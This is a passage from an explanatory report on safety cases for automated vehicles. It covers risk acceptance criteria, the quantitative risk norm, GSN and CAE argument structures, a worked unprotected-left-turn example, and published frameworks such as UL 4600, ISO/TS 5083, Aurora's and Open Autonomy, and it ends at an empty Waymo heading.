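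A city deciding whether to admit the service may care about the safety of the whole vehicle, because the taxis would replace old cars as well as their drivers. But a comparison of whole vehicles doesn't support a claim that the computer drives better than a person, so a developer who makes that claim should compare the two in similar cars.

### The competent and careful driver

An average of all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The new UN regulations therefore use a competent and careful human driver as the standard. UN News shortens this to a "competent human driver", but "careful" matters because many people who can drive well don't always do so.

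Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act uses the same standard as a minimum, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the statement of safety principles, proposes keeping it there. The Act also requires the principles to aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. The Law Commissions had earlier offered two alternatives: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a system that is safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how to turn that into a standard.

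Careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for British motorists, but it doesn't correspond to a known crash rate. National statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest, and a careful driver who causes a crash may no longer be considered careful. Regulators have therefore tended to describe how such a driver behaves. The Department for Transport groups the behaviours under vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to conditions. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, defines the standard for one kind of system as the proficiency of a driver who would qualify for the national training programme for driving examiners.

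In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that UN guidance accept more than one approach to setting a safety standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking national differences into account. They could assess the system's behaviour or compare the system with a reference driver, which may be a mathematical model with a set reaction time and braking force.

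The British consultation then argues that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and will improve road safety. The inference from careful behaviour to equal safety is weaker for a machine than for a person. An examiner who watches someone drive well for forty minutes can assume that they will also recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume, but an ADS that drives just as well might not. The behavioural standard is still useful for judging individual decisions, but a developer also needs evidence about rare failures and the harm they cause.

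### A budget for each kind of harm

A single death rate is a poor design target because it leaves out injuries and doesn't show which collisions engineers should prevent first. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose a more detailed risk budget in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*. They worked at the Swedish research institute RISE and at companies developing automated vehicles.

They wanted to replace the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, in which engineers list possible malfunctions and the situations where each could cause harm. That method works for a braking fault in an ordinary car because engineers can estimate how often a driver needs to brake hard. With an ADS, that frequency depends partly on how the system chooses to drive. If it detects that its brakes are weak, it can slow down and leave larger gaps. Engineers also can't show that a list of traffic situations is complete.

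Under the quantitative risk norm, the developer defines consequence classes, such as light injuries, serious injuries and deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each. The classes can also include frightening near misses and damaged bodywork. The developer then sorts every possible incident into types, without gaps or overlaps, and sets a frequency limit for each type. Each limit becomes a safety goal, such as keeping the frequency of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at speeds under 10 km/h below a stated value.

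An incident type can contribute to several classes. In one of the paper's invented examples, 70% of slow collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. The developer has to add up the contributions and check that, for every consequence class *j*:

*f*(*j*,1) + *f*(*j*,2) + … + *f*(*j*,*n*) < *F*(*j*)

Here *f*(*j*,*k*) is how often incident type *k* leads to consequence *j*, *n* is the number of incident types, and *F*(*j*) is the acceptable frequency of that consequence. The example service could take its limit for deaths from the EU figure and choose limits of 4 serious and 20 light injuries a year. All the other numbers in this table are invented as well.

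| Incident type | Incidents allowed a year | Light injuries | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist, below 10 km/h | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist, 10 km/h or more | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Another vehicle | 20 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | | **16.4** | **3.8** | **0.18** |
| **Limit** | | **20** | **4** | **0.20** |

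This allocation meets the norm, assuming that 5% of the faster collisions with pedestrians and cyclists are fatal. If better data showed that the share was 8%, these collisions would cause 0.16 deaths a year and the total would rise to 0.24. The developer would then have to keep these collisions below 1.5 a year instead of 2, or reduce deaths elsewhere in the allocation.

The same budget covers both faults and SOTIF problems. This is an advantage over treating them separately, since the harm to an injured cyclist is the same in either case. The method does not determine how large the budget should be. Warg and colleagues call this an open question and expect the answer to lie between what society will accept and what the state of the art can achieve. They also expect some people to object to a company stating how many people it may kill or injure, but argue that existing standards do the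 same less openly.

Even a complete budget can be unfair. A norm could set a low limit on total deaths but allocate all of them to collisions with children, which the authors say would hardly be acceptable. A separate limit for children would expose the problem. But the authors also advise using only categories that engineers can turn into design requirements, and the vehicle's sensors may not be able to recognise every group that deserves protection. The developer would have to check outcomes for such a group separately.

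### What a better average can hide

Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient, even when the developer has calculated it correctly, partly because total harm can fall while harm to one group rises. Suppose human drivers covering the example service's distance would kill eight people in twenty years, four in vehicles and four on foot or on bicycles. If the taxis killed one person in a vehicle and five on foot or on bicycles, total deaths would fall by a quarter, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would rise by a quarter.

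The British accident-prevention charity RoSPA similarly warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers may hide important differences. The EU regulation addresses one version of this problem by prohibiting the system, in an emergency, from putting the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside, or weighing lives by personal characteristics. But risk can also shift without any such choice, for example because a camera detects dark clothing poorly.

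Koopman and Widen's objection to careless driving does not depend on how the harm is distributed. A person who has saved a thousand lives is still guilty if they then kill someone by running a red light, and Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the same standard. They imagine vehicles that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. Some evidence suggests that regulators think this way too. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars over a feature that let them roll through stop signs, without anyone having to show that the cars were less safe than average overall.

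Koopman and Widen also argue that avoiding blame isn't enough. If other drivers keep running into the back of a robotaxi because it brakes for no visible reason, those drivers may be legally at fault every time. But if the fleet has twice as many such crashes as human drivers do, its behaviour is part of the problem. Koopman and Widen therefore want developers to beat the human baseline both for crashes in which their vehicle was at fault and for all crashes.

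The case against judging safety by net risk is strongest when a known defect keeps hurting people and could be fixed cheaply, because a good average doesn't justify leaving it unfixed. A strict ban on shifting risk is harder to defend. Koopman and Widen concede that it could limit the technology's total benefit, and much of their case rests on how they expect the public to react, which they illustrate with hypothetical examples. Compliance with the ban would also be hard to check. The difference between four and five deaths in twenty years could easily be chance, so a developer would have to compare injuries or less serious incidents instead.

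### The cost of waiting

Stricter criteria can lead to more deaths if they delay a system that is already safer than human drivers. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled many possible futures to compare introducing automated vehicles when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in most of those futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Part of the gain came from the assumption that vehicles on the road would improve with experience.

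This argument is weakest in assuming that the developer knows the system is 10% safer. Suppose the example service has to decide whether to launch now or in five years. At the 2022 American rate, human drivers would cause 2.1 deaths over that distance. A system that was 10% safer would prevent 0.21 of them, but one that was 50% more dangerous would add 1.05. If these were the only two possibilities, launching now would save lives on average only if the developer were more than 83% confident that the system was 10% safer. Counting improvements from the fleet's experience would lower that figure, and a larger margin of safety would make the decision much less sensitive to error.

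Koopman and Widen think the industry glosses over this near-term risk. They point out that an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, after far less driving than human drivers average per death. They also regard early deployment as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. That objection is strongest if the system is more dangerous than human drivers at launch, since a system that is already safer for everyone also benefits present road users.

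The British government accepts a milder form of the delay argument. The Department for Transport expects that a standard above careful and competent driving would add to the international requirements, slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits. It also notes that nobody has defined a higher standard. These are good reasons not to impose an undefined requirement, but they would not apply to a specific one, such as a lower limit on collisions with cyclists, if developers could meet it without much delay.

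### How much safer the public wants these vehicles to be

Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving vehicles to be much safer than human drivers. In a study by Liu, Yang and Xu that Koopman and Widen cite, respondents would tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe, while broad acceptance would require vehicles a hundred times as safe. Based on the 2022 American rate, the tolerable level would allow the example service one death every ten to twelve years, and the broadly acceptable level would allow one about every 240 years. The EU's indicative figure allows one every five years.

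British evidence gives more support to the careful and competent standard. When the previous government proposed it, 56% of consultation respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, though they were not a representative sample. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet the proposed one.

For a later study, the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), members of the public learned about the standard and discussed it in six workshops across three places. They gave it moderate support. They were more accepting once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver, but many still found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. Some liked the idea of using the advanced driving test as a benchmark. A separate report by DG Cities found that requiring more than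 careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support.

The results are hard to compare because the studies measure different things. "Five times as safe" is a ratio of risks, while the workshop participants mostly talked about how a good driver behaves. People may also answer differently if told how many years of ordinary road deaths a stricter standard would involve. Developers can learn from these studies that matching the average driver is unlikely to satisfy many people, but not precisely what the threshold should be.

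### Combining the criteria

Koopman and Widen propose several requirements that must all be met. The system should have a positive risk balance in comparable conditions, with no net shift of risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups. Negligent driving should be extremely rare, and the vehicle should drive defensively when other people make mistakes. The developer should follow the industry's safety standards and reduce the risk of each behaviour as far as ALARP or the absence of unreasonable risk requires. The developer should also address ethical concerns such as transparency and accountability, and not shift blame for an immature system onto test drivers or customers.

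For the example service, this could mean fewer than 0.2 deaths a year, with a lower limit wherever a comparable human baseline is lower. The developer could set separate limits for pedestrians and cyclists within the risk norm. It would also need rules that apply however low the average risk is, such as fixing any software fault that makes the taxis run red lights, and it would need to record the safety measures it rejected as too expensive.

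This combination allows early deployment of a system that is only somewhat safer than human drivers, as long as the developer has good grounds for that estimate and does not use the estimate to excuse a defect it could fix. It doesn't remove every conflict. Someone would still have to decide, for example, whether to make a change that protects cyclists but might slightly increase the risk to passengers.

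The developer also could not confirm the death rate before or soon after launch. Even a fleet that caused 0.4 deaths a year, twice the limit, would have about a two-in-three chance of causing none in its first year. At launch, the developer has to use other evidence to support the claim that the service meets its threshold, and explain why that evidence predicts deaths and injuries.

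## Writing the argument

Engineers usually lay out a safety argument as a tree. The claim they want others to accept goes at the top, and they divide it into smaller claims until a test result, a calculation or a document can support each one directly.

### Stating the claim and drawing the tree

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends making the top-level claim about the absence of unreasonable risk instead of "safety". Engineers and the public understand "safe" differently, and the word can raise expectations of zero risk. The developer then adds the ODD and the acceptance criterion to the claim, because without them nobody could say what would make it false. For the example service, the claim might be that the taxis pose no unreasonable risk on the city's streets at up to 50 km/h, where "unreasonable" means more than 0.2 deaths a year or injuries above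 separate limits.

Many engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), is the current definition. A goal is a claim, and a solution is a reference to a piece of evidence. A strategy explains how a group of goals supports the goal above it. Context supplies definitions and limits, such as the ODD. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. Arrows connect these elements and may not form a loop, because a goal in the loop would then support itself.

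The author states a goal and its context, chooses a strategy, writes the goals that follow from it, and repeats these steps until each branch reaches evidence. If the evidence is too weak, SCSC advises the author to weaken the claim directly above it and recheck every higher claim that relied on that claim. For example, if the developer has tested cyclist detection only in daylight, it can claim only that the taxis detect cyclists in daylight. It then has to test at night or remove night driving from the ODD.

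SCSC states that GSN only documents an argument that somebody asserts and does not establish its truth. An author could draw an arrow from "the taxi has six cameras" to "the taxi avoids cyclists", and the diagram would still be valid GSN. The notation also leaves experts to judge for themselves how the parts of a divided goal combine, according to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026).

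Another common form is claims-arguments-evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument in CAE as the rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows five kinds of step: dividing a claim, making it more precise, calculating or proving a value in it, supporting it directly with evidence, and replacing it with a claim about something equivalent.

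Each step can have a side claim that explains why the step is valid. For example, if the developer replaces a claim about real taxis with one about simulated taxis, the side claim is that the simulated taxis behave like the real ones. Writing side claims is useful because a GSN author can easily leave such a condition unstated. But the templates often omit them to save space, and a real safety case would have to include them.

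### Four ways to divide the claim

The first major decision in writing the argument is how to divide the top claim. Each common way of dividing it makes some problems easy to see and others easy to miss.

| Divide by | Sub-claims for the example service | What this tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Faults, limits of the design and attacks each add little risk | Combinations, such as slightly weak brakes on an unusually slippery road |
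| Life-cycle stage | The company specifies, designs, tests, operates and updates the taxis properly | A car that drives badly although every stage followed its procedure |
| Scenario or ODD | Risk is low in each kind of situation, and when a taxi leaves its ODD | Situations that nobody listed |
| Driving capability | The taxis perceive, decide and move well enough | Errors that are harmless in one part of the system but dangerous in another |

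A safety argument can be divided into branches for faults, safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and cybersecurity. These branches match the existing standards, so a company can often give each one to an existing team. But the risks add up, so three branches that are each just acceptable on their own could together exceed the limit.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) first separates operation inside the intended conditions from operation outside them. By definition, these two categories cover all operation. Inside the intended conditions, the safety argument is based on identified hazardous scenarios, so a scenario that engineers miss is neither assessed nor given a safety measure. Loba and colleagues therefore add a separate claim about unknown scenarios and combine limits for individual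 scenarios with a statistical limit for the whole system. They have not yet settled how the two kinds of limit relate.

Dividing the argument by capability suits engineers because it follows the structure of the software, but the argument also needs claims about how the parts connect. Suppose the perception team promises that its software will detect 99.9% of pedestrians, and the planning team relies on that figure at every crossing. If most of the misses occur in low sun, the figure is far too high for a taxi driving toward the setting sun.

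A developer can reduce these gaps by dividing the argument one way near the top of the tree and another way further down. It can also sort the same hazards in a second way and look for any that the tree leaves out.

### A left turn across traffic

In a city that drives on the right, a taxi making an unprotected left turn crosses the oncoming lanes without a green arrow to hold back traffic, and also crosses the path of pedestrians in the side street. Suppose the example service runs in such a city and its taxis make one of these turns every 5 km, or 10 million a year. The developer's risk budget allows two collisions a year during these turns. The figures in this fragment are invented.

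- G1, goal: Unprotected left turns do not pose unreasonable risk.
  - C1, context: The turns take place within the ODD, on streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h.
  - C2, context: The risk is unreasonable if there are more than 2 collisions a year with people or vehicles whose path the taxi crosses.
  - S1, strategy: Divide the collisions by which driving capability failed, if any.
    - G2, goal: At most 0.5 a year follow a missed or late detection.
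      - Sn1, solution: Detection results for 300,000 turns that staff recorded in the city and labelled by hand.
    - G3, goal: At most 1 a year happens even though the taxi detects everyone in time and moves as planned.
      - A1, assumption: Oncoming drivers obey their lane markings and exceed the speed limit by at most 20 km/h.
      - Sn2, solution: 100 million simulated turns without a collision.
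    - G4, goal: At most 0.5 a year happen because the taxi does not move as planned.
      - Sn3, solution: An analysis of faults in the steering, brakes and computers, with track tests.

The step from G2, G3 and G4 to the limit in C2 is deductive, so if the three goals are true, the taxis must meet the limit. This is because every collision involves a detection failure, a taxi that didn't move as planned, or neither, and the three limits add up to 2. The developer has to defend separately the judgement that two collisions a year are reasonable.

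The steps from the evidence to the goals are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes each goal more likely to be true but can't guarantee it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, accepts inductive steps early in development if the author states the missing condition as a side claim, so that readers can see it still lacks support. More data can strengthen the step from recorded turns to future ones, but that step will always be inductive.

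### Finding and repairing the weakest inference

G2 and G4 both need more evidence, since 300,000 recorded turns are few compared with 10 million a year. G3 has a worse problem because its evidence depends on A1, which real drivers sometimes violate. If 100 million simulated turns produced no collisions, we could be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3 collisions a year, but only for traffic in which A1 is true.

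On 3 June 2022, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, was making an unprotected left turn. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), an oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The taxi predicted that the vehicle would turn right into its path, so it braked hard partway through the turn. The vehicle went straight on and hit the taxi's right rear side. According to the police report, the other driver was most at fault, but the developer of the example service would still have to count this collision under C2.

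The crash is a defeater for A1, that is, a stated reason why part of the argument might be wrong. A GSN author can record it by drawing a dashed arrow from the recall report to A1 and putting a cross through A1.

Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. At that rate the example service would have about 80 a year, although a single crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Even a few drivers who break A1 could push the service over the limit in G3. If the taxis met such a driver once in every 10,000 turns and collided in 1% of those encounters, they would have 10 collisions a year, ten times the limit.

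Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced its operating area. It then released new software, which it determined would have chosen a path that avoided the crash, and gradually reintroduced the turns. That finding is good evidence that the software can handle a repeat of the same crash, but weaker evidence that it can handle drivers who break the rules in other ways. The developer of the example service therefore needs an argument about such drivers in general.

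It could begin by filming the city's junctions to estimate how often the taxis would meet drivers who break A1. Suppose it estimates 1,000 encounters a year, of which 700 would be at junctions where the oncoming side has a lane only for buses or right turns. The developer could stop making unprotected left turns at those junctions and replace the branch under G3 with this one:

- G3, goal: At most 1 collision a year happens even though the taxi detects everyone in time and moves as planned.
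  - S2, strategy: Separate turns in which an oncoming driver disobeys the lane markings, or exceeds the limit by more than 20 km/h, from all other turns.
    - G5, goal: At most 0.5 a year happen in the other turns.
      - Sn2, solution: 100 million simulated turns without a collision.
    - G6, goal: At most 0.5 a year happen in turns with such a driver.
      - C3, context: The taxis make no unprotected left turns at junctions where the oncoming side has a lane only for buses or right turns.
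      - Sn4, solution: A camera survey, which indicates 300 such encounters a year at the remaining junctions.
      - Sn5, solution: 5,000 simulated encounters, modelled on those in the survey, without a collision.

Sn5 shows with 95% confidence that the rate in G6 is below 0.2 a year, if the survey and the simulator are accurate. The developer no longer has to assume that everyone obeys the rules, but it does have to give evidence that both are accurate. For the simulator, that means comparing the simulated drivers with real ones, especially how they react when a taxi stops in front of them. In CAE this is a substitution step, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes as converting something measured into something useful.

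The repair also adds risk elsewhere. A taxi that avoids a junction has to drive further or turn somewhere else, and any collisions on the detour count against the service's overall budget.

### The car and the company

Most of the left-turn fragment is a product argument, because it draws on what the taxi does. A process argument draws on how the company developed and checked the taxi. For the camera survey, process evidence might include the instructions given to the people who counted encounters and a second person's check of a sample of their work. This evidence would give a reviewer more reason to trust the figure of 300, but it wouldn't show how many of those encounters end in a collision.

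Loba and colleagues propose a structure that includes both kinds of argument. In the process argument, the company shows that it can develop a vehicle free of unreasonable risk, and in the product argument, it shows that it has done so. They place adherence to standards and compliance with the law under the process argument, and both require more than completing a checklist. There is no agreed set of standards for automated vehicles, so a company has to explain which ones it chose and why. It also has to turn legal wording into engineering requirements, with few court rulings to guide the interpretation.

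The team adds one part that explains the system and its terms to outsiders, and another on how the company dealt with uncertainty in the argument. These additions come from the team's own experience of writing and assessing arguments. They seem sensible, but the paper doesn't test whether this structure helps reviewers find more mistakes.

### Designing the car and the argument together

If the developer had written A1 before it designed the taxi's prediction software, it could have required the software to account for drivers who disobey lane markings. Finding the problem after the software is finished is more expensive, and the developer then has a strong reason to look for evidence that defends the existing design.

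In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba and a second team call for developing the system and the argument together from the start. In their experience, many carmakers still leave the argument until the end. They warn that an author who collects evidence first tends to build the argument around whatever is available. To show how serious the consequences can be, they cite the inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, in an accident over Afghanistan in 2006 that killed all 14 people aboard.

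The team proposes a three-phase life cycle for the argument, based on six requirements, three from earlier publications and three from the team's own expertise. In the first phase, baselining, the company prepares a general argument that could apply to many systems. In the second, evolution, engineers revise it as the design develops, filling in details of the particular vehicle and its ODD, removing parts that don't apply and adding missing ones. The third, continuous maintenance, begins with commercial operation, when the company uses field data to check whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

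The case study concerns automated trucks that travel between logistics centres on motorways and slip roads. Heavy snowfall is outside their ODD. The top goal is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, for example because heavy snow begins to fall during a journey. In the general argument, the team had divided this goal into two:

- The truck correctly determines conditions such as the road type and snowfall.
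- The truck recognises from those conditions that it has left its ODD.

A truck that recognises heavy snow but keeps driving could still meet both goals. When the team applied the argument to the trucks, it added a third goal, that recognising an exit causes the truck to carry out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. The team concluded that the general argument probably needed the same correction, because other projects would start from it.

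For the maintenance phase, the team suggests monitoring how often the trucks fail to detect heavy snowfall. If they miss it too often, the company might change the sensors or restrict the ODD further. To calculate this rate, the company would need another source of weather data, since a truck has no record of snowfall it didn't detect. The team also suggests measuring how often manoeuvres to reach a minimal risk condition succeed.

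The case study is a small example the team constructed to illustrate its method. It shows how applying a general argument to a particular vehicle can expose a missing step, but it doesn't show that following the life cycle leads to safer trucks or better arguments. The case for starting early is still strong, because a design is easier to change before the company has built and tested it.

### From a risk budget to a driving speed

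*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) proposes a way to connect a risk budget, which limits how many collisions a fleet may have in a year, to a taxi's choice of speed on a particular street. The work comes from the Swedish automated driving company Zenseact and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, and it starts from the quantitative risk norm of Warg and colleagues.

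Their top goal is that the ADS is acceptably safe to operate. Two goals support it. The system must statistically meet the norm, and the norm must include every kind of loss that could occur within the ODD. To meet the norm, the vehicle needs a model of its situation that includes its own abilities and uncertainties, such as how well it can currently see and brake. It then estimates how likely each kind of loss would be for a given way of driving, compares this with the frequency the norm allows, and rules out behaviour that is too risky. They call this precautionary safety. The argument also includes the goals that the models are valid within the ODD and that the vehicle stays inside it.

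Suppose the example service's taxis pass 10 million rows of parked cars a year, and a pedestrian steps out close in front of a taxi once in every 100,000 passes. That makes 100 encounters a year. If 10% of them led to a serious collision at 50 km/h and 1% did at 35 km/h, the taxis would have 10 serious collisions a year at the higher speed and 1 at the lower. To stay within a limit of 2 serious collisions a year, they would have to slow down before any pedestrian was visible.

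The calculation depends on how often people step out. If the true figure were five times as high, the taxis would have 5 serious collisions a year at 35 km/h, while their calculations still predicted 1. Gyllenhammar and colleagues include a goal that the company keep collecting operating data to confirm or reject such models. They also point out that a developer doesn't need its own ADS to gather data on how often such events happen, and can look for rare ones in crash statistics, although some rare events have not happened yet.

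The norm can include every loss because its categories describe outcomes, and an "other" category covers any loss the rest leave out. But the vehicle's estimates also depend on the events that lead to those losses, and an "other" category doesn't help the vehicle calculate how likely an unforeseen event is. At a lower level, the argument therefore depends on the assumption that engineers have properly considered all statistically relevant adverse events, which again raises the problem of listing everything that can happen on a street.

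The complete fragment has 20 goals and no solution nodes, because the team leaves the evidence for future work. It identifies research gaps for 11 of the goals, including how to obtain reliable estimates of what the sensors can currently detect and how to make the risk calculation fast enough to use while driving. A developer could use the fragment to plan its design and research, but would have to fill those gaps before relying on it to release a vehicle.

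## Published argument frameworks compared

Developers can start from safety argumentation frameworks published by companies, research groups and standards bodies. These are reusable schemes for building an argument, covering which top claim to make, how to divide it and what evidence to attach. None of them supplies everything a developer needs. For example, the standard UL 4600 lists topics but contains no argument, and the self-driving company Aurora has published the upper part of an argument without its evidence.

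### UL 4600, a catalogue of topics

UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision. Its first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2020), requires a claim-based safety case and includes long lists of prompts for cars and delivery vehicles. The third edition added trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

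Wagner and Carlan describe the prompts as critical questions of the form "Have you considered this?" The prompts cover much more than driving, including maintenance, charging and towing. A prompt about maintenance might lead the developer of the example service to notice that its argument relies on clean cameras but that nobody is assigned to clean them.

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) report in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a paper from the driverless taxi company Waymo, that UL 4600 defines "acceptable" by reference to the overall risk set out in the safety case itself. The standard sets no limit of its own, so one developer might set that risk at 0.2 deaths a year and another at 2, and each would have to persuade its assessor that the figure was reasonable. Loba and colleagues add that UL 4600 has criteria for judging a safety case but no process or requirements for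 constructing the argument.

It also doesn't cover testing prototypes with a human supervisor on board. In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, an account of Aurora's experience, Beuse and Lieu (2023) call this the most notable gap they encountered, because Aurora was doing such testing and had to write its own claims for it.

The standard is still being maintained. CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US Consumer Product Safety Commission notice, announced an April 2026 meeting of the standard's technical committee.

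### ISO/TS 5083, a process with examples

*Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, trucks and buses. It follows the order of development. The developer defines what the system should do, chooses risk acceptance criteria, derives safety requirements, designs and verifies the system, validates it, and monitors it in operation.

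The document defines an ADS safety case as a structured argument that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety" for a given feature in a given environment. This is slightly weaker than the claim in UL 4600's definition, that the system is safe, because engineers can aim for safety and fail to achieve it.

The annexes take up about 110 of the 158 pages. All of them are informative, so they contain examples, not requirements. The examples include a numerical acceptance criterion, a way to validate a system by computing collision rates, and the organisation of a robotaxi service. A developer can use the example criterion as a model but has to choose its own number.

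ISO/TS 5083 is more useful on assumptions about the world outside the ADS. The 2025 edition replaced a 2020 technical report and clarified requirements that people or organisations, rather than the ADS, have to meet, such as instructions for first responders. For the example service, this could mean recording that the fire brigade needs to know how to switch off a taxi, and then confirming that the brigade knows.

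The industry can have made only limited use of the document so far. It exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it came out in April 2025, which probably includes most of the driverless vehicles now on the road. ISO has also listed it as due for revision since December 2025.

### Joining the standards

UL 4600 helps a developer check the argument for missing topics, and ISO/TS 5083 helps it organise the work that produces the evidence. Neither replaces the other, and companies have to combine them themselves. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, propose combining the two because they consider the standards on faults (ISO 26262) and design limits (ISO 21448) insufficient from Level 3 upwards. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) draws on even more standards,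 including ones for writing requirements, testing software and managing quality.

Combining standards doesn't fill every gap. ISO/TS 5083 also excludes safety during development, so a company using both documents would still need its own argument for putting prototypes on public roads. The two documents also differ in scope at Level 3. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, assumes that no human is expected to intervene in the driving, but a Level 3 system relies on a person who takes over on request. Its developer would have to add claims about whether that person is awake, understands the request and responds in time.

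### Aurora's five principles

Uber's self-driving unit was the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars, according to Wagner and Carlan. Their company, Edge Case Research, reviewed Uber's framework before publication. Aurora bought the unit in 2021 and adopted the framework.

Aurora's top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five principles support it:

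- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal driving, when everything works as intended.
- Fail-safe: it is acceptably safe after a fault, such as a damaged sensor or a burst tyre.
- Continuously improving: the company finds, evaluates and resolves anomalies that could affect safety.
- Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Most claims about cybersecurity belong here.
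- Trustworthy: the public can have confidence in the company, including its safety culture.

The framework contains every claim that Aurora might need, and the company selects from them for each use. For trucks with a trained operator on board, the safety case includes claims about hiring, training and monitoring operators. For trucks without one, Aurora removes those claims and adds others, such as that the truck can reach a minimal risk condition after a fault. By 2023, Aurora was maintaining safety cases for driving with an operator and expected to maintain several for driving without one.

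Aurora keeps its claims general on purpose. One requires the company to continually review "prevailing industry best practices and standards" and document its adherence, without naming any. Beuse and Lieu explain that this lets Aurora drop an outdated standard without rewriting the argument. However, the claim could also be true of a company that reviewed every standard and followed few of them. An outside reader would need the evidence to tell the difference, and Loba and colleagues note that the published version doesn't include any.

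Beuse and Lieu also write that each claim needs one person responsible for completing its evidence, which is difficult in practice because the work often involves several departments. The diagrams don't show this difficulty. For just the claim about standards, they expect evidence from the trustworthiness branch that Aurora surveys new standards, and evidence from the proficiency branch that engineers turned those standards into requirements.

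### Open Autonomy's three pillars

Edge Case Research drew on its work with developers to write the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework. The top claim is that the "autonomous driver" (the system that drives the vehicle) is safe enough to operate in its ODD. Three pillars support this claim. The first, "Live It Right", is that the organisations building and operating the vehicle have a sound safety culture and management. The second, "Engineer It Right", is that they identified the hazards and designed and tested the system rigorously. The third, "Operate It Right", is that the safety measures work in service and that the company deals with newly discovered hazards.

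Wagner and Carlan accept that a developer can't demonstrate a positive risk balance before it has enough road data. They instead use a "positive trust balance", which combines validation, engineering rigour, safety culture and feedback after release. This is a more honest basis for a launch decision than a death rate that nobody can yet confirm, but a reviewer still has to judge how far a good safety culture can make up for limited road data.

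At the lower levels of the framework, engineers draw a quantitative fault tree for each hazard, a diagram showing which combinations of causes lead to the hazard and how often each should occur. Suppose the example service's taxis meet a pedestrian at a crossing in low sun 20,000 times a year, the cameras miss 1% of these pedestrians, and the lidar, a laser sensor, misses one in 1,000 of those the cameras missed. The taxis would then overlook a pedestrian 0.2 times a year.

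Each claim also has a safety performance indicator (SPI), a metric that casts doubt on the claim if it crosses a set threshold. In this example, the developer could monitor how often the lidar detects a pedestrian the cameras missed. If the cameras turned out to miss 3%, the expected number of overlooked pedestrians would rise to 0.6 a year, and the developer could act before anybody was hurt. The lidar's miss rate would be harder to confirm, because neither sensor would record the pedestrians that both missed.

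Despite its name, the framework is only partly open. Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of the argument because they believe safety should not be a competitive advantage. They did not intend to publish the templates for evidence documents, and they described the catalogues of lower-level argument patterns and SPIs as future publications.

Wagner and Carlan describe Open Autonomy as a "meta" framework that companies can adapt, and they map Aurora's five principles onto its three pillars. The match is close, but Aurora's principle of resilience includes cybersecurity, which Open Autonomy did not yet address in 2024. A company that moved its argument from Aurora's framework to Open Autonomy could lose its cybersecurity claims without noticing. Wagner and Carlan don't report a completed safety case based on the framework, and they invite readers to send them defeaters.

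### Waymo's hazards and acceptance criteria

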